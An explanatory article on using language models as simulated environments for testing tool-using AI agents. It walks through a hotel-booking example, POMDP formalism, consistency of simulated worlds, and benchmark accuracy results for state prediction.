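# Language models as simulated environments for testing AI agents

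## What is an environment simulated by a language model, and what happens in one turn?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a search engine, a booking system or a command line, to carry out a task. Testing an agent requires an environment, which is the software, data and rules that respond to what the agent does. In a simulated environment, a second language model writes the responses in place of real software. For example, when the agent uses a booking tool to request a hotel room, the second model reads the request and a description of the hotel, then writes the confirmation that a real booking system would have returned.

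Researchers call the model that simulates the environment a language world model, a language environment simulator or an emulator. The word "simulator" covers all three. The agent under test is the model whose behaviour the test measures. The same model can fill both roles in one test, with different instructions for each.

### Tool calls, observations and judges

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program treats some of that text as commands. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and the arguments it accepts, and the model writes a tool call such as `check_room(2)`. The program passes the call to the environment, collects the reply, called the observation, and adds it to the text that the model reads next. An observation from a business application is usually a short block of structured data, while one from a command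 line is whatever the terminal prints.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) defines one turn as an action and the observation returned in response. A task can take many turns. Tasks in *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional jobs, average about 16 tool calls each. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a turn as everything from the user's message to the agent's answer, so a single turn can contain several tool calls, which the paper calls steps. The narrower definition suits simulators better because a simulator has to get the reply to each call right.

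After the last turn, someone or something has to decide whether the agent succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, which is the full record of the attempt, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, a flight-booking agent may end by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A short program can check the database for the reservation. If there is no database, testers usually give the transcript and a list of criteria to another language model, the judge. A test in a simulated environment can therefore involve three models (agent, simulator and judge), and Chuang and colleagues add one more to play the customer.

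### Real systems, coded environments and simulators

The agent sees only tools and replies, so a tester can put quite different things behind the same tools.

The most faithful way to test the agent is in the hotel's live booking software, where every observation is accurate. But every booking is also real, and takes a room off sale until staff cancel it. The system also changes between tests. If another guest books room 2 overnight, Tuesday's agent faces a harder problem than Monday's. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists high cost, safety risks, privacy and irreproducibility as the reasons agents often cannot be trained or tested in the real world.

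A coded environment is a replica that programmers write. AppWorld, a large one that Trivedi and colleagues published in 2024, imitates nine everyday applications, including Amazon, Gmail and Venmo, and fills them with data for about 100 fictitious people. *ProST* (2025) reports that AppWorld has 457 APIs (the individual functions an agent can call) and 101 database tables holding 370,000 rows. The database holds the state of this world, and only executed code can change it. The same call on the same state gives the same reply, and the tester can reset everything before the next run. Coded environments do contain mistakes, but each mistake remains the same until a programmer finds and fixes it.

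With a simulator, a language model writes each reply instead of code computing it. The hotel's state exists only in the description that the tester wrote in advance and the calls and replies so far, and the model generates each new reply from that text. This makes the method very flexible, because a model that can describe roughly how hotels work can also answer a call that no programmer anticipated. However, the replies are not guaranteed to be consistent. The tenth reply may contradict the second, and an identical call can get a different answer on a second run.

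Testers often simulate an environment with a language model because they have no real code to run. Hu and colleagues point out that no public environment exists for triaging emergency patients, handling a nuclear reactor alert or processing customs declarations. The software for these jobs belongs to hospitals, utilities and governments, and outsiders cannot access it. Their benchmark covers 100 job scenarios in 65 specialised domains and uses a simulated environment for every one. These jobs also tend to involve irreversible actions, so a tester cannot safely use real patients to find out whether an agent would discharge the wrong one.

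Programming an environment also takes a lot of work. Chuang and colleagues cite the figures for AppWorld, which has nine applications. It took 14 months and required about 60,000 lines of code for the engine that runs the applications, another 40,000 for the benchmark built on it, and some 1,800 automated tests. That work is done only once, though, and thousands of later test runs can use the result. Simulators also need preparation. Chuang and colleagues write out a user goal, the starting facts and the expected final state for each of their 208 scenarios, and Hu and colleagues run every task several times to remove those that are impossible or trivial. Hu and colleagues describe the work as moving "from an engineering problem into a configuration problem". Simulators probably save the most work for a tester who wants many different domains and only a few tasks in each.

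*Qwen-AgentWorld* plays down cost and argues for simulators because they give testers more control. A tester can tell a simulator, in ordinary language, to return only part of a result or to fail intermittently, conditions that a real system seldom produces on demand. Hu and colleagues do this by adding fault rules to the simulator's instructions. Some faults are obvious, like a timeout, while others are silent, like a list that stops after two entries with no warning. Chuang and colleagues mention that a company can also test an agent against tools that its engineers have not finished building.

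The tester loses real data. A simulator can produce a plausible answer to a query about drug interactions, but it generates the values instead of looking them up. Hu and colleagues accept this limit and recommend additional tests in a real environment wherever exact figures matter. *Democratizing Tool Learning* (2026), which trains agents on simulated tools, treats this limit as less serious. Suppose a simulated weather service reports light rain and 52 °F in Seattle on 18 April. On this view, the actual weather matters less than whether the agent picked the right tool, passed the right city and date, and read the answer correctly.

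That seems right for a fact that nothing else in the task depends on, as long as the answer stays the same later. If the agent asks again and the service now reports sunshine, the agent faces a contradiction that no real service would have produced, and the tester learns little from what the agent does next.

### What the simulator has before the first call

Before a run, the tester supplies an environment specification, a text that contains all the simulator's starting information about its world beyond what the model learned in training. Hu and colleagues divide their specifications into four components. The system prompt contains rules of behaviour, which cover how prices work, how to handle errors and how to format replies. The tool schema lists the functions that the agent may call, with the type of each argument and an example of the output. Each environment has between two and ten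 tools. The initial state records the starting facts as structured data. The state description explains what the fields of that data mean and how they change. For example, it includes a note that the field `remaining_inventory` goes down after each booking.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* uses five parts, and they overlap with those four without quite matching them.

| What the simulator needs | Hu and colleagues | *Qwen-AgentWorld* | For a small hotel |
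|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of behaviour | System prompt | Task description | Only an available room can take a booking |
| Possible actions | Tool schema | Action space | `check_room`, `book_room`, `cancel_booking` |
| Starting facts | Initial state | Initial state (optional) | Three rooms, one out of service |
| Meaning of the fields | State description | No separate part | `rooms_available` counts rooms that a guest could book now |
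| Sample exchanges | Example outputs in the tool schema | Demonstrations | A sample call with its reply |
| Special conditions | Fault rules, added to the system prompt | Simulation instruction (optional) | "The first booking attempt times out" |

A terminal example from *Qwen-AgentWorld* shows how detailed such a text can get. The task description tells the model to predict exactly what a Linux terminal would print. The initial state gives the operating system, the installed packages with their version numbers, and a disk with 41 GB free. Eight demonstration turns follow, starting with the download of a code repository. The final part is a simulation instruction that overrides the initial state by reducing the free disk space to 2 GB, so that a large software package downloads normally but fails while unpacking, with the error message for a full disk. The instruction also specifies that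 if the agent later checks how full the disk is, the answer should be 100 per cent.

The starting facts deserve the most attention, because the model makes up whatever they leave out. If the specification doesn't include a room 4, a call to `check_room(4)` should produce an error, but a model trained on text about many hotels may just as easily describe a double room with a balcony.

### Booking room 2

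Take a hotel with three rooms, of which the third is out of service. The agent has the three tools in the table, and its task is to reserve a room for a customer. The initial state might look like this:

```json
{
  "rooms": {
    "1": {"status": "available", "booking": null},
    "2": {"status": "available", "booking": null},
    "3": {"status": "out_of_service", "booking": null}
  },
  "bookings": {},
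  "rooms_available": 2,
  "next_booking_number": 101
}
```

This block is the latent state, which is everything true in the hotel at that moment, whether or not the agent has seen it. The agent has seen none of it yet and knows only its task and tools. It calls `book_room(2)`.

The simulator first has to read the action and check that it is valid. For `book_room(2)`, it checks that a tool of that name exists and that 2 is an acceptable argument. A call to `book_room("sea view")` should fail this check and return the error that a real system would give for a malformed request. If the simulator instead reported that the room was occupied, the agent would try to solve the wrong problem.

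The simulator next checks the preconditions, which must hold before the action can go ahead. Room 2 exists, is in service, and has not been booked, so the booking can proceed. If the agent had asked for room 3, the simulator should have refused and left every field unchanged. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for simulators, tests this by requiring the list of changes to be empty when an action fails. A simulator can also be too strict and block a correct action by inventing a rule, such as refusing to book room 2 because the customer gave no passport number when the specification has no rule about passports.

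Once the preconditions hold, the action takes effect. Liu and colleagues write the effects of a call as a list of additions, modifications and deletions, each tied to a place in the state. For this booking the list has five entries:

```
modify   rooms.2.status         "available" → "booked"
modify   rooms.2.booking        null → 101
add      bookings.101           {"room": 2}
modify   rooms_available        2 → 1
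modify   next_booking_number    101 → 102
```

The agent's call named one room but changed the hotel's state in five places. The change of status is the direct effect. The drop in `rooms_available` is a side effect, which nobody requested but which follows from the rules. A simulator that updates only room 2 will miss it. Liu and colleagues would class this call as medium complexity, their label for calls that make three to six changes.

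Some changes happen without any action by the agent. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the direct effects of an action from what the environment then does by itself. For example, the agent turns on a tap, and the cup in the sink fills with water. In the hotel, the equivalent would be an unpaid reservation that lapses at six o'clock while the agent is doing something else.

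Finally, the simulator writes a reply. A reasonable one is `{"success": true, "booking": 101, "room": 2}`. This shows the agent a small part of what has changed. It leaves out that the hotel now has only one free room, and the simulator shouldn't include that if the real system wouldn't. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark for simulators, calls this interface fidelity, meaning that the reply has the same fields and level of detail as the real system's.

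A coded environment runs separate code for each of these steps, but a simulator may never write out the intermediate ones. In Hu and colleagues' set-up, the model returns an observation, and the updated state is only implicit in the conversation so far. The models in *Qwen-AgentWorld* reason in text before they answer, sometimes at length. In one terminal example, an agent requests data from a web server on its own machine and passes the result to a formatting program. To predict what appears on the screen, the model works out that a required package is missing, so the server never started and the request fails. An option in the command makes it fail silently, so the formatting program receives empty input and prints a particular error message. In a sample of 129 such reasoning traces, the model interrupts itself with "Wait!" and reconsiders 1,347 times, or about ten times per turn.

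*Qwen-AgentWorld* defines the simulator's task as predicting each observation from the specification, the earlier actions and observations, and the new action, so the simulator's reasoning from earlier turns is not carried over. After the booking, its input contains an initial state in which room 2 is available and, further down, a reply that confirms booking 101. Nothing in the input states that room 2 is now taken or that one room is left. The simulator has to work that out again at every turn, from a history that keeps growing. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in their benchmark by supplying the full current state with each call.

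### Checking the room again

A careful agent now verifies its work and calls `check_room(2)`. This tool only reads, so nothing in the hotel should change. A good simulator finds the earlier confirmation and answers:

`{"room": 2, "status": "booked", "booking": 101}`

A simulator that has lost the booking answers:

`{"room": 2, "status": "available", "booking": null}`

The second reply is wrong only because it contradicts the confirmation one turn earlier. It has the right fields, "available" is a valid status, and it matches the initial state in the specification. Saban and colleagues count this as a failure of read and write persistence, the skill of keeping a written value unchanged until something explicitly overwrites it. Liu and colleagues call the silent loss of earlier changes state drift. A current model would rarely make this error with one turn between the booking and the check,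 but the error becomes much more likely when dozens of unrelated calls come between them.

The effect on the test depends on what the agent does next. It may conclude that the booking failed and call `book_room(2)` again, which leaves the customer with two reservations, and the judge may well mark the agent down for the duplicate when it reads the transcript. Or the agent may tell the customer that the system is unreliable, which accurately describes what it saw but fails the task. An agent that never checked would have passed. The error therefore penalises the more conscientious agent, and a tester who looks only at the final scores would trust the wrong one.

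Other errors take longer to notice. Suppose the simulator confirms the booking correctly but still treats the hotel as having two free rooms. None of the three tools displays that count, so the agent sees nothing wrong until a later answer depends on it, such as when the simulator grants a request it should have refused. Liu and colleagues score the reply and the updated state separately because a correct reply does not guarantee a correct state.

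Cancellation is a good test of both. `cancel_booking(101)` should free room 2, bring the count back to two, and leave room 3 out of service. A second `cancel_booking(101)` should fail, because the booking no longer exists. A simulator that imitates hotel software in general, without keeping track of this hotel's state, may confirm the cancellation both times. Simulators also add things that are not in the specification. In an emergency-ward scenario from Hu and colleagues, one added two empty rooms, and the agent put a patient in one of them.

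### From text games to benchmarks

The idea grew out of text games, in which a player types a command such as "open the door" and reads what happens. Ordinary code keeps track of the world in most of these games, but around 2020 AI Dungeon had a language model generate all of it, "with inconsistent results", in the words of Wang and colleagues. Tool use gave the technique a more practical purpose. In *ToolAlpaca*, Tang, Deng and colleagues (2023) wanted thousands of examples of tool use to train small models on, but had no working access to most of the tools, so they had ChatGPT play a "tool executor". After a check of each request's format and parameters, ChatGPT read the tool's documentation and wrote the response. ToolEmu, from the same year, used emulated tools for safety testing. According to *CM2* (2026), they helped to identify risky behaviour without any real tool infrastructure.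 In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested how often such a simulator is right by comparing GPT-4's predictions with the code of 31 text games. Hu and colleagues used simulators to examine agents in April 2026. Benchmarks of the simulators themselves came later that year from Liu and colleagues in May, the Qwen Team in June, and Saban and colleagues in October. The Qwen Team also presented two models trained specifically to simulate environments, while Saban and colleagues divided the job into 19 skills and tested 20 models on them.

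## How is the interaction modelled as a partially observable decision process?

The hotel simulator wrongly reported a booked room as available. Defining what it should have replied requires a general account of what an environment is, and many papers on simulated environments use the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It came into AI from operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces the POMDP with a robot that has to find its way around an office building where different corridors can look alike. An agent in a booking system is in a similar position, because it sees only the replies to its own calls.

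### The parts of the process

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent always sees the current state. Kaelbling and colleagues drop that assumption and add two parts that describe what the agent sees instead. They write the whole process as a tuple, which is an ordered list:

```
(S, A, T, R, Ω, O)
```

| Symbol | Read aloud | Meaning | In the hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | "S" | The set of possible states | Every arrangement of rooms, bookings and counters |
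| A | "A" | The set of actions | Every call the agent can make |
| T(s, a, s′) | "T of s, a, s-prime" | The transition function: the probability of ending in state s′ after taking action a in state s | Booking a free room leads to one particular new state with probability 1 |
| R(s, a) | "R of s, a" | The reward expected at once for taking action a in state s | Usually zero until the task ends |
| Ω | "omega" | The set of possible observations | Every reply the tools can return |
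| O(s′, a, o) | "O of s-prime, a, o" | The observation function: the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′ | Checking a booked room returns "booked" with probability 1 |

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, so the state must include any information from the past that affects what happens next. For example, if an unpaid reservation will lapse at six o'clock, the state must include that deadline, even if no tool displays it.

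The reward matters less during a test than in training, because the agent is usually scored only once, at the end. *Δτ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents whose tools change between versions, scores the final state of the environment and whether the agent met the user's constraints. When a judge has only the transcript, the reward depends on what the agent was shown and not directly on the state.

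Kaelbling and colleagues make the observation depend on the action and the state it leads to, while the survey by Li and colleagues uses the state before the action. This difference can matter in the hotel example. The first `cancel_booking(101)` succeeds and removes booking 101, while a second, identical call fails and changes nothing. Each call needs a different reply, but the action and resulting state are the same, so a function of only those two can't give the right reply to both. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a larger state solves such problems. Here, one extra field recording whether the last call succeeded would be enough.

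Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, avoid the choice by producing the new state and the observation together:

```
(s′, o) ~ P(· | s, a)
```

The next state and the observation are drawn together from the distribution P, given the current state and the action. The wavy sign means "drawn from" and the vertical bar means "given".

Splitting an environment into these parts also helps show where a test differs from real use. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, most of them fairly small, while disturbing one part at a time. Changing the observations, by adding typos to the text the models read or paraphrasing it, reduced accuracy by less than 5 per cent. Changing the transitions, by making the first tool call fail temporarily, reduced it by roughly 30 per cent.

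### From a history to a prediction

An agent that cannot see the state can still assign a probability to each state that the environment might be in. This distribution is the belief state, b, and b(s), read "b of s", is the probability of state s. After an action a and an observation o, the new belief is:

```
b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)  ÷  Pr(o | a, b)
```

The sign Σₛ means "add up over every state s". The new probability of state s′ is the chance of observing o there, times the total chance of having arrived there from any earlier state, divided by the overall chance of observing o. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes the update as a prediction followed by a correction. The sum gives the predicted probability of s′ after the action, and the rest of the formula adjusts that probability using the observation o.

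Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example in which a robot moves along a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal, and only it looks different from the others. When the robot tries to move east, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves west. If it meets a wall, it stays where it is. At first the robot is equally likely to be on squares 1, 2 and 4. After it tries to move east, the predicted probabilities for the four squares are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The robot does not see the goal, so the correction sets the third probability to zero and divides the others by their sum, 0.667, which gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45.

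For a robot, that 0.667 is only a scaling factor. For a simulator it is the most important number in the calculation, because it is the probability of the observation itself:

```
Pr(o | a, b) = Σₛ′ O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)
```

Calculating this for every possible o gives the predictive distribution, which is the probability of each reply given the history and the new action. An ideal simulator would draw its reply from this distribution. In the corridor, it would show the goal in a third of runs and an ordinary square in the rest.

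The history enters this formula only through b. Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief state a sufficient statistic, meaning that if it is correct, further detail about past actions or observations adds no information about the current state. In principle, a simulator could therefore discard the transcript and keep only the belief state, but in practice there are far too many states. Kaelbling and colleagues name this as a weakness of their methods, which require every state to be listed separately. A hotel with 100 rooms, each either free or booked, already has more than 10³⁰ states. A language model that writes a plausible reply at best approximates this calculation, and its output doesn't show how closely.

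### Three ways to write down a simulator

Hu and colleagues define their simulator with a formula that resembles a coded environment:

```
(s′, o) = f(s, a; c)
```

The next state s′ and the observation are a function of the current state s and the action, with the environment specification c held fixed. In practice the state is only implicit in the conversation, so the simulator does not take s as a separate input or return s′. The formula describes how the simulator should behave, and testing is needed to find out whether it does.

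*Qwen-AgentWorld* leaves the state out of the formula. With h for the history of earlier actions and observations, its predictor is:

```
ô = f(c, h, a)
```

The hat on the o, read "o-hat", marks a prediction. *Qwen-AgentWorld* distinguishes stateless environments, such as web search, from stateful ones, such as a terminal, where each command can change what later commands do. It uses the same predictor for both, so it keeps no separate record of a terminal's files, although such a record is much more important for a terminal than for a search engine.

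Long and colleagues write the usual language world model in the same way, as a draw from a distribution given a description of the environment, the history and the action. Their own system adds an explicit record of the state. They also explain that when the simulator runs on its own, each predicted observation is added to the history. From the second turn onwards, the simulator therefore bases its predictions partly on text it generated.

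Some of the evidence is in the agent's actions rather than the observations. Long and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes `report.txt`. The terminal may print nothing, but a later attempt to read the file should produce an error. In that case the simulator's past replies contain no sign of the deletion, so it has to work out the effect from the command.

Liu and colleagues remove the need for this reconstruction by supplying the state:

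```
(ô, Δ̂) = f(s, a, code(a))
ŝ′ = Apply(s, Δ̂)
```

The model takes the current state, the tool call and the tool's program code, and predicts the reply and a list of state changes, Δ̂ ("delta-hat"). Applying those changes to the current state gives the predicted new state. Liu and colleagues describe this as turning a partially observable process into a fully observable one.

| | Hu and colleagues | *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Liu and colleagues |
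|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Specification, history, call | Specification, history, call | Current state, call, tool code |
| Output | Reply | Reply | Reply and list of changes |
| Latent state | In the formula, but only implicit in the text | Not in the formula | Written out before and after |
| What the model must do | Reconstruct the state, apply the call, write the reply | The same | Apply the call, write the reply |

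Hu and colleagues and *Qwen-AgentWorld* describe the same procedure with different formulas. Liu and colleagues use a different procedure, which has a clear advantage for measurement. Every sample starts from a correct state, so one mistake cannot cause the next, and a wrong answer must come from misapplying the call. However, a good score does not show whether the model could have recovered the state from forty turns of conversation. The method also requires runnable code, which testers who turn to simulators often lack. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that environments with implicit rules, or with no executable reference, need separate validation.

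### What the agent and the simulator cannot see

A simulated test is partially observable for both the agent and the simulator. The agent cannot observe the state of the environment, and neither can the simulator unless the tester supplies it at every turn. According to Zhou and colleagues, a tool-using agent cannot observe the user's underlying intent, the actual implementation of every tool or whether each service is working, among other things. The simulator has the specification, which may settle some of these, but it still has to infer what later tool calls have changed.

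Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), who trained models to simulate text games and other environments, give the example of a closed drawer. The game does not show the agent what is in the drawer, but the contents affect what happens when the agent opens it. A tester can include the contents in the simulator's starting text and hide them from the agent. They supplied full starting states for the household game ALFWorld and the science game SciWorld. They could not do so for the game TextWorld or the simulated shop WebShop, so the simulator had to rely on the interaction history and general knowledge.

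A simulator can be uncertain about its own world because it lacks information or because it makes a mistake with the information it has. In the original hotel, the starting state is complete and the tools are deterministic, so the same call in the same state always has the same result. The correct belief after any series of calls therefore puts probability 1 on a single state. A simulator that reports room 2 as available after booking it had the information it needed but worked out the answer wrongly.

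The other reason is that nobody ever decided the fact. If the specification doesn't mention whether room 1 has a bath, the simulator can't find the answer in the history, however carefully it checks. It has to choose an answer and keep to it. Long and colleagues build this distinction into their system by treating a missing entry in the state as unknown rather than as evidence of absence. Otherwise, a simulator might report that a file does not exist because the tester did not list it.

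### When is a simulated world consistent?

A history is consistent if at least one possible world could have produced every observation in it. A possible world is a starting state that the specification allows, followed by changes that the rules allow. In the notation above, there must be a path of states along which every transition and observation has a probability above zero.

The belief update provides an equivalent test. Its denominator is the probability of the latest observation. If that probability is zero, the formula divides by zero and the new belief is undefined, because no state fits what the agent has seen. This happens when the simulator confirms booking 101 and then, with no cancellation in between, shows room 2 as available.

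In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea for a language model that hosts the word-guessing game. At each turn, they consider the set of words that still fit everything the host has said. If no words remain, the host has contradicted itself.

Consistency is a modest requirement, since a simulated hotel in which room 1 is out of service in every run may be consistent and still be a poor model of hotels. A simulator's replies also need to match the specification. When the emergency-ward simulator of Hu and colleagues added two empty rooms, its replies were consistent with each other, because a ward with four rooms could have produced them all, but they did not match the ward the tester had described. A checker that compares replies only with each other would miss this error.

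### Inventing a fact late or fixing it early

Suppose that, under the specification, exactly one of the hotel's three rooms is out of service, and each is equally likely to be the one. A programmer would choose the room at random before the run and store the choice. A simulator without a stored state has to generate the answer when the agent asks. If it does this correctly, the result is equivalent to choosing the room in advance.

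The reason is the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of several facts together is a product of conditional probabilities:

```
Pr(x₁, x₂, x₃) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × Pr(x₃ | x₁, x₂)
```

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the conditions of three rooms, exactly one of which is out of service, with each equally likely. The probability of x₁, x₂ and x₃ together is the probability of x₁, times the probability of x₂ given x₁, times the probability of x₃ given both. When the agent checks room 1, the simulator reports it out of service with probability 1/3. If so, the other two rooms must be in service. If room 1 is in service, two candidates remain, so room 2 is out of service with probability 1/2. If room 2 is also in service, room 3 must be out of service.

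Multiplying along each path gives 1/3 for room 1, 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 for room 2, and 2/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/3 for room 3, the same probabilities as if a programmer had drawn the room at the start. This holds even if the agent checks the rooms in a different order or chooses each call based on the last reply, because its choices depend only on what it has already seen and so carry no extra information about the hidden room. More generally, if every reply is drawn from the exact predictive distribution, each complete transcript is as likely as it would be with a world fixed in advance.

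This depends on the word "exact". A simulator could ignore its earlier answers and draw each room's status anew, with a 1/3 probability that the room is out of service.

| Rooms out of service | Probability | Possible under the specification? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8/27 | No |
| One | 12/27 | Yes |
| Two | 6/27 | No |
| Three | 1/27 | No |

In 15 runs out of 27, or 56 per cent, the answers describe a hotel that could not exist. Yet each answer taken separately has the right probability. Over thousands of runs, each of the three rooms would be out of service a third of the time. A tester who checked the rooms one at a time would find nothing wrong, because the error is in how the answers combine.

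The problem gets somewhat worse with more rooms. If exactly one of 100 rooms is supposed to be out of service, but each room's status is drawn independently with a 1/100 chance of being out of service, about 63 per cent of runs will have either no such room or more than one.

A small error in the simulator's probabilities can cause a contradiction only if it gives some probability to a reply that should have none. Suppose room 1 is in service, and the simulator then puts room 2 out of service with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5. The frequencies are slightly wrong, but the simulator still describes a possible hotel, provided that it then gives the right answer for room 3. To stay consistent, it must above all exclude the replies that earlier ones have ruled out. This is easy with three rooms and one rule, but much harder when a total, a price and a list of guests from three different replies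 all limit what the next reply can be.

Baldelli and colleagues show that even an exact simulator, if it invents facts late, can give inconsistent answers when the same conversation is continued more than once. They copy a partly finished conversation from a secret-word game into several branches. In one branch they ask the model for its secret word, and in each of the others they ask whether the secret is a particular word that fits the game so far. A model with a fixed word would confirm the word it named in the first branch and reject the rest. Standard chat models failed this test regardless of size. Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a model whose only input is the public conversation cannot both leave the secret undecided and answer as a fixed secret requires. If two words still fit, some question has a different correct answer for each. The conversation is the same in both cases,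 so the model's answer has the same distribution in both and cannot be right for both words.

The equivalence from the chain rule still holds, because it concerns the probabilities of single runs, while branching compares several continuations of one run. Suppose that room 1 of the hotel is in service and the tester copies the run, so that one copy of the agent checks room 2 and the other checks room 3. An exact simulator without a stored state reports "out of service" with probability 1/2 in each branch, independently. In half of such pairs, it therefore reports either two faulty rooms or none, and the two branches cannot describe the same hotel, although each is consistent by itself.

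This matters to a tester who reruns an agent from the middle of a run to see where a different decision would have led, or who wants two agents to face the same hidden facts. In the hotel case, the tester can fix the problem by writing the faulty room into the specification. The proof by Baldelli and colleagues does not rule this out, because it covers only models that see nothing but the public conversation, and it assumes that the secret can vary while that conversation stays the same. A specification hidden from the agent gives the simulator the same secret in every branch. This works only for facts the tester thinks of beforehand.

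### Customers and clocks

Many tests also include a customer the agent must talk to, usually played by another language model. The customer's wishes are part of the hidden state, because they affect what happens next and the agent cannot see them. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, divides the state into a database part and a user part, which consists of the instructions given to the simulated customer and the conversation so far. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) explains that the transition function is deterministic for calls to database tools, which ordinary code handles, but not for messages to the customer, because a language model samples the replies.

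If a hotel guest wants a quiet room but mentions it only when asked, the agent needs to ask, because booking the first free room may fail the task even if every tool works correctly. Kaelbling and colleagues do not formally distinguish actions that gain information from actions that change the world, so asking the guest a question is modelled as an action in the same way as booking a room.

In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the customer can also change the state of the environment. The benchmark tests technical support for mobile phones, where the agent can switch on roaming in the company's system but only the customer can turn off airplane mode. *τ²-Bench* models this as a decentralised POMDP, a POMDP with more than one player, so the agent and the user each have their own actions and observations. The state contains the company's database, the condition of the user's phone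 and a log of everything that has happened. Because coded tools determine what the user can see and do, the simulated user has less to make up. Barres and colleagues report that it has an error rate of 16 per cent, against 40 per cent for the simulated user in the retail part of τ-bench, where the user has no such tools.

In these benchmarks the database is real code. If one language model simulates the hotel instead and another plays the guest, each has to infer part of the state from text, and their inferences can conflict. For example, the guest model may say it received a confirmation that the hotel model no longer recognises.

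Some inputs come from neither the agent nor the customer. The commonest is the time. Liu and colleagues write these runtime inputs as ξ, the Greek letter xi:

```
s′ = T(s, a; ξ)        o = O(s, a; ξ)
```

Here T and O return a definite state and reply instead of probabilities. When ξ is fixed, the same state and action always give the same result. Without ξ, the hotel can seem random. For example, a check on room 2 just before six o'clock finds an unpaid reservation and a check just after six finds a free room, although the agent did nothing in between and the stored data did not change.

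A simulator cannot recover a runtime input that does not appear in the text it is given. Liu and colleagues give the example of a tool that checks a one-time password and records the time of the check. None of the seven models they tested predicted the recorded time. The closest was off by about 34 seconds, which is a sensible guess but counts as a wrong state under exact matching. Such an error is harmless for most purposes and is not good evidence that the model misunderstood the tool.

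A wrong date can do more damage. In one of Hu and colleagues' tasks, an agent has to authorise the return of an order delivered on 10 November 2023, with a 30-day return window. One simulator, GPT-5.2, treated 2026 as the current year and refused the return because the window had expired, although the specification contained no such check. The agent therefore failed a task that it had handled correctly. A line giving the current date would probably have prevented this. *Δτ-Bench* similarly sets another outside input, the version of the tools, before each run and keeps it fixed until the end.

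Fixing every runtime input makes a coded environment repeatable, but a simulator may return different replies to the same call on different runs, because language models usually generate text partly at random. If the specification determines the correct reply, that variation comes entirely from the simulator.

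## How accurately do language models predict a single change of state?

The most direct way to check a simulator is to give it a correct starting state and one action, then compare its output with what the real environment did. This measures one-step fidelity, which does not include the errors that build up over a long run.

### Text games and GPT-4

Wang and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2024. They altered 31 text games so that each game recorded its objects and their properties before and after every action. They followed a winning run through each game and tried every valid action at each step, which produced a dataset of 76,369 transitions called ByteSized32-State-Prediction. They tested GPT-4 on 2,954 of these transitions, including many in which the action changed nothing. GPT-4 received the current state, the action and the rules of the game, and had to write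 the next state.

When something in the game changed, GPT-4 predicted the next state correctly in at most 59.9 per cent of cases. Wang and colleagues also tested two kinds of change separately. GPT-4 reached 77.1 per cent accuracy on the direct effects of an action, but only 49.7 per cent on changes that then happen without further action, such as a cup filling under a tap. When it had to predict both at once, it tended to update what the action affected and leave everything else unchanged. It made few errors on yes-or-no properties. Most errors involved arithmetic, common sense or science, such as the temperature of heated water.

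Four of the researchers attempted the same task on five games where GPT-4 performed especially poorly. They scored 80 per cent on a sample where GPT-4 scored about 50 per cent, so a person could work out many of the answers that GPT-4 missed.

In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) used the same games to test how much training could improve predictions. They first trained a very small model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to imitate a much larger model's answers. They then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote several predictions for each transition, a program compared them with the recorded next state, and training made the accurate ones more likely.

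| Accuracy | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 38.9% | 83.7% | 73.9% |
| Something changes | 24.2% | 33.8% | 51.6% |
| All transitions | 32.9% | 63.2% | 64.8% |

GPT-4's 51.6 per cent is lower than the 59.9 above because it comes from a version of the task in which the model lists only the differences between the two states. Overall, the small model almost matched GPT-4. However, roughly seven-eighths of its improvement came from the 59 per cent or so of test transitions in which nothing changes, so reinforcement learning mostly taught it when to predict that the state will stay the same.

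### Correct replies and wrong states

Text games are very different from business software, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Liu and colleagues tested seven newer models on 400 tool calls from 167 coded environments, including a fund manager's records and a login service. To collect the calls, they let an agent work in each environment and recorded every call, its reply, and the state before and after. Each model then used the tool's code and the state before the call to predict the reply and the state changes.

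The reply counts as correct only if it matches the real one character for character. The state counts as correct only if applying the predicted changes gives exactly the real new state. The state doesn't change in 100 of the samples, because the call either fails or only reads data. The other 300 involve between one and twelve changes.

| Model | State correct, nothing changes | State correct, something changes | Reply correct, something changes |
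|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 23.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 22.7% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 22.7% | 72.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99% | 22.7% | 21.3% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 21.3% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 17.3% | 12.0% |
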